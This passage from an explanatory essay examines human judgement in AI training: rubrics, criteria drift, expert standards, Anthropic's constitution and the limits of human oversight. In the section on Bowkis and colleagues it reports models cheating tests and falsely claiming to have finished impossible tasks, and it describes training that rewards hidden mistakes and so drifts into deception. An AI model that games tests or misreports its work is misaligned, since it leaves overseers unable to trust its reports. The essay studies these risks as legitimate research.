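The two answers get similar rewards, though a doctor would think one much worse than the other. In a weighted sum, good working can make up for a dangerous recommendation. Gunjal and colleagues got better results by giving the judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. So the most successful version put the criteria into words but left the combining to the judge model. Dawes recommended the opposite for human judges, leaving the combining to a formula.

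The next table compares ways of training the same small model, using scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that physicians' rubrics mark.

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's score from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
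| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those written by a model that had a good answer to work from. The expertise may therefore have been in the answers, with the model able to put enough of it into words. HealthBench favours training on rubrics because it also marks answers with rubrics, but this training improved results on a multiple-choice science test too. Later research covered by the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) found that combining rubrics with automatic checks that answers are correct worked better than either alone.

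A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than a separate rubric for each question. With only that list, the judge would have had no warning about the 780 units. But leaving the criteria about likely mistakes out of the separate rubrics made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the models had written those criteria poorly, because foreseeing mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise.

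### Criteria that change during grading

People also find it hard to foresee mistakes. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners write criteria for grading a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the model's outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers call "criteria drift".

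Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, but the software made them finish the process and start again to do so. These five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two people began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to match their earlier grades, and a consistency check would have counted this as a success.

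Writing a criterion down could also hide a disagreement. All nine people wanted no hashtags in the output, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether and another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check for the symbol, so it matched only the second person's grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare graders with courts, which keep encountering new kinds of case. Their study is weak evidence for this, because people spent at most 40 minutes on a task that most of them had not chosen. A teacher who has marked essays for 20 years probably has steadier standards. But the study suggests that it is sensible to grade some cases before writing the criteria, and then to grade those cases again.

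### Expert standards for AI news answers

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) follows roughly this order. The researchers work for Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations of this kind, so they have an interest in showing that expert standards are worth having. They interviewed senior experts about particular AI answers to questions about the news, asking what the experts had noticed and what would have changed their verdicts. Staff drafted standards from the interviews and revised them against examples until other experts could apply them consistently. They then stopped changing the standards and adjusted an automated judge until it matched experts' labels.

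For neutrality, the experts settled on a flowchart that starts with the type of question. If a user asks for the case for one side, making that case counts as neutral and refusing does not. If a question contains a false premise, the answer has to correct it without overcorrecting.

Two experts then applied the standards separately to new material. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It also shows the automated judge's F1 score against the final expert labels. An F1 score of 1 means the judge found every case in a category and raised no false alarms.

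| Judgement | Agreement between experts | Automated judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, such as scholarly or commercial | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way an answer leans politically | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Agreement on political lean was just below the company's minimum of 0.67. The other figures are respectable, especially for neutrality, where we might expect people to disagree. But they don't show that the standards raised agreement, because Goldfarb and colleagues report no comparison with experts who judged the same answers without the standards.

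Goldfarb and colleagues compare the automated judge with two AI coding agents that had to write their own rubrics for source quality. The judge with expert standards agreed well with the experts on which sources were bad (a kappa of 0.79), while the agents reached 0.30 and 0.03. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that experts make tacit distinctions that a model can't easily infer from a task description and examples. But the experts' categories defined what counted as a bad source, and the agents never saw them. The agents also had no expert labels and only one chance to revise, whereas the company repeatedly refined its judge against expert labels. The gap may therefore come from the labels as much as from the written standards, and Goldfarb and colleagues plan further tests to separate the effects of expert input.

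### Giving reasons as well as rules

Anthropic made a related change in how it describes the behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Its first constitution for them, published in May 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude*, 2026), was a list of separate principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist (Nolan, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, 2026). The January 2026 version mostly explains why Anthropic wants Claude to act in certain ways. Anthropic uses the document to generate training conversations and rank possible responses, according to its *Claude’s new constitution*, so the document is also a source of training data.

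*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares rules with judgement. Rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away, but they fail in unforeseen situations. Judgement can adapt to these but is harder to predict and evaluate. The constitution therefore keeps a few absolute rules for cases where mistakes would be very harmful, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Otherwise it relies on Claude's judgement, much as an employer trusts an experienced professional to work without a rigid checklist.

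They also worry that a model might learn the wrong lesson from an unexplained rule. If Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the user's interest, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. As with the moles and the pen marks, the same behaviour fits more than one rule.

Some evidence suggests that written reasons can determine which rule a model learns. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained two models on the same examples of cheese preferences. One model had already been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordable prices, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Each model then generalised to the value described in its documents. In May 2026 Anthropic also reported that showing Claude examples of good behaviour was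 often not enough, and that teaching it to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective. Both results come from Anthropic, which also wrote the constitution, and they suggest that reasons affect how a model generalises, which is useful only if the reasons are good.

The constitution depends on tacit judgement rather than turning it into explicit knowledge. Askell and colleagues ask for "genuine care" and practical wisdom, and rely on Claude having learned from human writing what these look like. Someone without that background could not apply the document, just as Ryle's chess player could not apply his maxims. Two people with that background might still disagree about whether a particular answer was caring.

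### When written criteria help

Written criteria seem to help most when the reader can recognise whether a case meets them but would not have thought to check. Once a rubric includes the risk of correcting acidity too fast, for example, a judge model can easily check whether an answer mentions it. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, judge models of every size picked the better of two medical answers more often with rubrics, and the smallest models gained the most. A model may need some minimum level of ability to benefit, though. When Cho and colleagues repeated their first study with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, none of the written steps it had produced improved its replies compared with no guidance.

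Criteria help less when applying them takes the same judgement they were meant to replace. For example, two people who disagree about whether a proposal is good may disagree just as much about whether it is novel. In TASTE, the researchers' rubric helped Fable 5 but made almost no difference to Kimi K3, and naming the journals in each tier only modestly helped models judge research pitches.

Judging each criterion well may also not be enough to judge the whole well. The news judge agreed well with experts about individual sources, but its scores for the sourcing of whole answers correlated with theirs at only 0.37. This may be partly because most answers were similarly well sourced, which would leave little variation to predict.

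The neutrality standards, which produced fair agreement on a difficult question, pair each rule with examples of answers that pass and answers that fail. Parents and teachers do much the same in McDowell's account. When two experts disagree, a developer could add the disputed case to the examples, along with the reason for the final decision. Later judges could then compare a new case with this precedent, even if nobody could state the rule that covered both.

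## What if the judges agree and are wrong?

Judges can agree with one another, repeat their judgements a year later, and still all be wrong. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) uses the story of an early twentieth-century doctor to show that people can learn the wrong lesson from practice. The doctor often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was giving them the disease. The hospital's records would have supported his predictions, and a model trained on those records would have learned to treat his hunches as reliable.

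### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flaws in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition:

1. The environment is regular. It contains cues that reliably go with what happens next, even if the expert can't say what they are.
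2. The expert has had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback.

Neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. Nurses in one study could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviewers who asked about particular babies identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses had seen many sick babies, and test results soon showed them whether they had been right.

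Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock's long study, published in 2005, found that expert forecasters predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Feedback on such forecasts is also slow, sparse and ambiguous. Stock trading provides much faster feedback but still doesn't meet the first condition, since a share's price should already reflect any public information that could help predict its future price.

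Professionals often meet the conditions for only part of their work. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. AI safety researchers are probably in a similar position. They soon find out whether an experiment runs, but they may never learn whether a proposal they rejected would have produced useful results. So researchers' 77% agreement on the pairs in TASTE is weaker evidence that they are right than the same agreement between neonatal nurses would be.

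Kahneman and Klein argue that people's confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, because people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy. So the strong confidence that TASTE required from its judges may have raised agreement without raising accuracy.

The two conditions are most useful for predictions, because a cue is valid only if it correlates with some outcome. They are harder to apply to questions like whether a chatbot's answer was caring, where people may disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

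### How training could hide mistakes

Shared mistakes matter more if AI developers rely on human judgement to decide whether a model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Each generation of agents helps to produce a safety assessment of the next, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work:

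1. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results show about the model's behaviour elsewhere. This is a fuzzy task.
2. Human judgement on some of these tasks is systematically flawed, so reviewers will approve some work that is wrong.
3. Training agents to win reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss.
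4. Agents that share training data and internal parameters will tend to make the same mistakes, so many papers that agree may be weaker evidence than they appear.
5. In most fields, later results expose mistakes. Here, people might discover the mistake only after they had deployed a dangerous model.
6. So a safety assessment could survive careful human review and still be disastrously wrong.

The third step depends on how reviewers respond to flawed work. Suppose that agents write three kinds of report, and that each round of training makes each kind more common in proportion to how often reviewers approve it (the numbers are invented):

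| Kind of report | Share at the start | Reviewers approve | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 70% | 36% |
| Contains a mistake reviewers notice | 20% | 10% | About 0% |
| Contains a mistake reviewers miss | 10% | 90% | 64% |

Training has removed every visible mistake, but it has also made most of the reports wrong. Most of the reports are wrong only because reviewers prefer those with hidden mistakes to sound ones. If they approved both at the same rate, hidden mistakes would level off at 12.5% of reports. Reviewers might well prefer flawed work in some cases, since a mistake can make a result look cleaner or more important than it is. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online discussion, describes the same process with misleading answers. Training discourages the ones that raters catch and reinforces the rest, so accidental misrepresentation can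 develop into sophisticated deception.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose that ten papers each double the odds that a model is safe. If the papers are independent, they raise even odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. But suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are no evidence either way. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 5% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%), roughly 50 times the estimate that treated the papers as independent, even if every paper is correct about what it measured.

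### Are the premises true?

Bowkis and colleagues define the tasks they worry about as ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so the second premise amounts to a claim that alignment research contains important tasks of this kind. They support it partly with the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. This example shows that a whole field can share a mistake, but not how often that happens. The disagreements in TASTE don't settle the premise either, because they show that researchers' judgements are noisy, whereas a mistake that everyone shared would look like agreement.

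It is also unclear whether agents' mistakes will be harder to catch than people's. Human researchers also want reviewers' approval and share many biases. Bowkis and colleagues reply that training optimises agents for approval more strongly, and that agents may make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

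They also cite evidence that models cheat. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Both models date from spring 2026. These results show that models sometimes misreport their work, but a false report that an impossible task is finished is easy to catch. The argument depends on how often a careful reviewer misses a mistake in a research paper, which these results don't measure.

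Developers could make the judges' mistakes less correlated by using models from several companies, though these models learn from much of the same text. They could also study how weaker models fail, since those failures do less damage. These measures weaken the fifth premise for today's systems. They help less with a model more capable than its reviewers, because methods that worked on weaker models may stop working.

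### Could models learn judgement from tasks with right answers?

A more hopeful reply is that developers may not need human judgement on fuzzy tasks at all. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that training on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will also make models good at tasks nobody can check. Models already write well, even though writing can't be checked against an answer key.

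Bowkis and colleagues answer that writing is a fuzzy task people can judge fairly reliably, so models could have learned it from human feedback. The researchers worry about tasks that people can't judge reliably. A developer would need to know whether the skill had carried over to those tasks, but would have no reliable way to measure it. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the results of honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may learn only how to predict the results of bad tests.

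This is a good reason not to assume that judgement will carry over, but developers can still collect evidence about whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways. One is to have non-experts supervise a model on tasks that only an expert can judge, then ask an expert how the model did. The other is to test models on finished research whose results they could not have seen in training. If skill learned from checkable tasks regularly carried over in such tests, it would be more reasonable to expect the same where no expert exists.

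The evidence so far is mixed. Tong and colleagues' model transferred well from citations to review scores, but Gong and colleagues' management models did poorly in other fields. Neither result shows what happens when every available judge makes the same mistake.

### Why errors cannot simply be subtracted

If people make systematic mistakes, a developer might hope to learn what the mistakes are and correct for them. This works for a thermometer that always reads one degree too high, because someone can compare it with an accurate one. It could also work for doctors' diagnoses that are later checked by biopsy. It is much harder when the developer wants to know what people value, because no other instrument measures values directly.

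Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they go wrong in pursuing it. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R says how much the person values each action in each situation, and the planner p turns those values into behaviour, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the result:

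p(R) = behaviour

Many combinations of p and R give the same behaviour. Suppose a grant reviewer always chooses a familiar proposal over a bold one (the case is invented):

| Reading | Value of familiar proposal | Value of bold proposal | How she chooses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is cautious and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Familiar |
| She wants discoveries but is too afraid of risk | 0 | 1 | Subtracts 2 from anything new, then takes the higher value | Familiar |

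On the first reading, a model meant to help her should recommend familiar proposals, while on the second it should recommend bold ones to correct for her fear. Watching her make more choices won't help, because both readings predict them all. The problem remains even when, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and argue roughly as follows:

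1. Any full account of a person's values and planning is enough to work out the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd accounts need little more than that description. One says that the person values nothing and just behaves this way. Another says that whatever the person does is exactly what they value most.
3. These absurd accounts are therefore among the simplest that fit.
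4. A realistic account also has to record which biases the person has and how strong each one is, so it is probably more complicated.

Any account of a person's behaviour also has an opposite that is almost as simple, because it only adds one minus sign to the values and another to the planning. For example, behaviour that fits someone who pursues R well also fits someone who values the exact reverse of R and always does the worst thing by their own standards.

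The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, and the fourth is a plausible conjecture. For example, an irrelevant number that people have just seen can change how much they are willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would have to include such details for every bias.

One objection to the proof is that people work out each other's wishes all the time. Nobody who sees a friend lose at chess concludes that the friend wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and say that observation alone can't supply them. So a model may still be able to learn what people want, but the proof shows that somebody has to choose some assumptions first.

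Asking the reviewer what she wants would probably help, but interpreting her answer requires an assumption about when people describe themselves accurately. She might say she wants discoveries because she does, or because it sounds better than admitting to caution. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. Language models are trained on many human opinions about what counts as a mistake, so they may have learned the usual assumptions, but a developer who relies on those assumptions also accepts people's errors about what counts as a mistake.

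### What a person would think after more time

One such assumption is that people judge better when they have had time to think. A developer could then train a model to predict the judgement a person would reach after long reflection, instead of the one they gave first. Careful judgements take a long time to collect, though. If checking a lecture for errors takes five hours, collecting millions of labels is impractical.

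Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tested whether quick judgements could make up for a shortage of slow ones. Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true. Some statements required rough estimation, such as the claim that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others were claims by politicians, which people could research online. For the estimation questions, people gave a first answer within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had up to three more minutes. For the political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgements.

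They then hid most of the slow judgements from several programs and had the programs predict hidden ones. The table shows the average squared error of one of the best programs, a simple statistical model, where 0 is perfect.

| Slow judgements left in the training data | Estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| About 10% | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| About 3% | 0.114 | 0.127 |
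| None: always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |

With only 3% of the slow judgements on the estimation questions, the program kept about 60% of its advantage over always predicting 50%. So quick judgements can replace many slow ones in training. But the best predictions were still poor, and this program didn't use the wording of the question or the identity of the person answering. It relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it couldn't make useful predictions about a new one.

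Evans and colleagues say their data were unsuitable. Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, and they couldn't distinguish most differences between people from noise. Their programs were also far weaker than current language models, which could make much better use of the questions' wording. A more lasting limitation is that the questions all had right answers, and even the slow judgements took only a few minutes. The researchers also asked scientists how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their own work, which is closer to research taste, but couldn't get enough answers.

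Nobody can check a prediction of what someone would think after a year of reflection without waiting a year. The person may also reach different conclusions depending on what they read first or whom they talk to. Some people may not settle on one view, as the repeated changes of verdict on moral dilemmas suggest. More time probably helps people catch a misread sentence or a wrong sum, but it may help less when they have a mistaken theory, since they can spend the extra time finding better arguments for it.

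### Working with unreliable judges

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks a human overseer has no hope of judging everything consistently. He thinks we can expect the overseer's judgements, at most, to be right in obvious cases and roughly informative in others. He therefore suggests asking the overseer to compare two actions directly, without first scoring each one.

His example is whether Alice should drink a cup of coffee. An overseer could estimate how happy she will be in a year with and without the coffee, then subtract. If each estimate is typically off by 10 points and the errors are independent, the difference will be off by about 14 points (10 × √2), which is much larger than any effect of one coffee. Someone who compares the two options directly can ignore everything else in Alice's life.

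To handle contradictory preferences, Christiano suggests having two AI agents propose actions and rewarding each according to how its proposal compares with the other's. This resembles Nash learning from human feedback. Once neither agent can do better by changing its strategy, neither proposes anything that the overseer finds clearly worse than an available alternative. This guarantee is useful when the overseer is inconsistent, but it offers no protection if the overseer consistently prefers the wrong action. Christiano accepts that a powerful agent may find and exploit any flaw in the overseer's judgement.

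Developers could also look for better overseers. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that many uncertainties about alignment concern human reasoning, emotion and bias, and that only experiments on people can resolve these uncertainties. They were especially interested in debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. AI systems at the time could not argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play both the debaters and the judge.

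Experiments like this could show who judges well and whether training helps, provided the experimenter knows the answers and the judge doesn't. The developer would then have to hope that the best judges are also the best on questions without known answers. But skill in one part of a job may not extend to another, as with Kahneman and Klein's auditors. Irving is also a co-author of Bowkis's 2026 paper, which concludes that choosing judges carefully, training them and using structured discussion probably won't be enough, because human judgement is fundamentally limited.

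### Breaking a judgement into parts

If a question is too hard for any judge, people may still be able to judge its parts. In some versions of debate, the two sides narrow their dispute until the judge only has to decide one step on which the whole argument depends. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a question this way is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they see two problems. Some parts will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model shows about an ordinary one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason, like those of the ten papers.

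Some judgements may not have parts that anyone can state. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, an online essay, raises this objection to Christiano's idea of HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can pass smaller parts to further copies. The essay expresses doubt that any number of these steps would reproduce the intuitions of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician known for finding results by sudden insight.

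In one well-known story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The numbers to the left of one house, x, add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and n is between 50 and 500. The puzzle reduces to

x² = n(n + 1) / 2

which gives house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction, a kind of endlessly nested fraction, that gave the solution for every such street. He said that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer had to be a continued fraction.

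A reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that this was less mysterious than it sounds. The puzzle leads to Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions, and Ramanujan had worked with these for years. The reply also cites Bruce Berndt, who proved the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. If so, his intuition was the sort of fast recognition that Kahneman and Klein describe, and it was made up of steps even if he no longer noticed them.

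This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Breaking an expert's intuition into steps may take far longer than the expert took to have it, and may require new theories. In mathematics, people can often skip this work because a proof lets them check a result without knowing how anyone thought of it. There is no such proof for a researcher's feeling that a seemingly unpromising proposal could lead to something useful. If a developer accepts only judgements that people can break into steps and follow, the model will never learn to act on that feeling, even when it is right. But accepting unexplained judgements as well means the model may learn from someone like the typhoid doctor.
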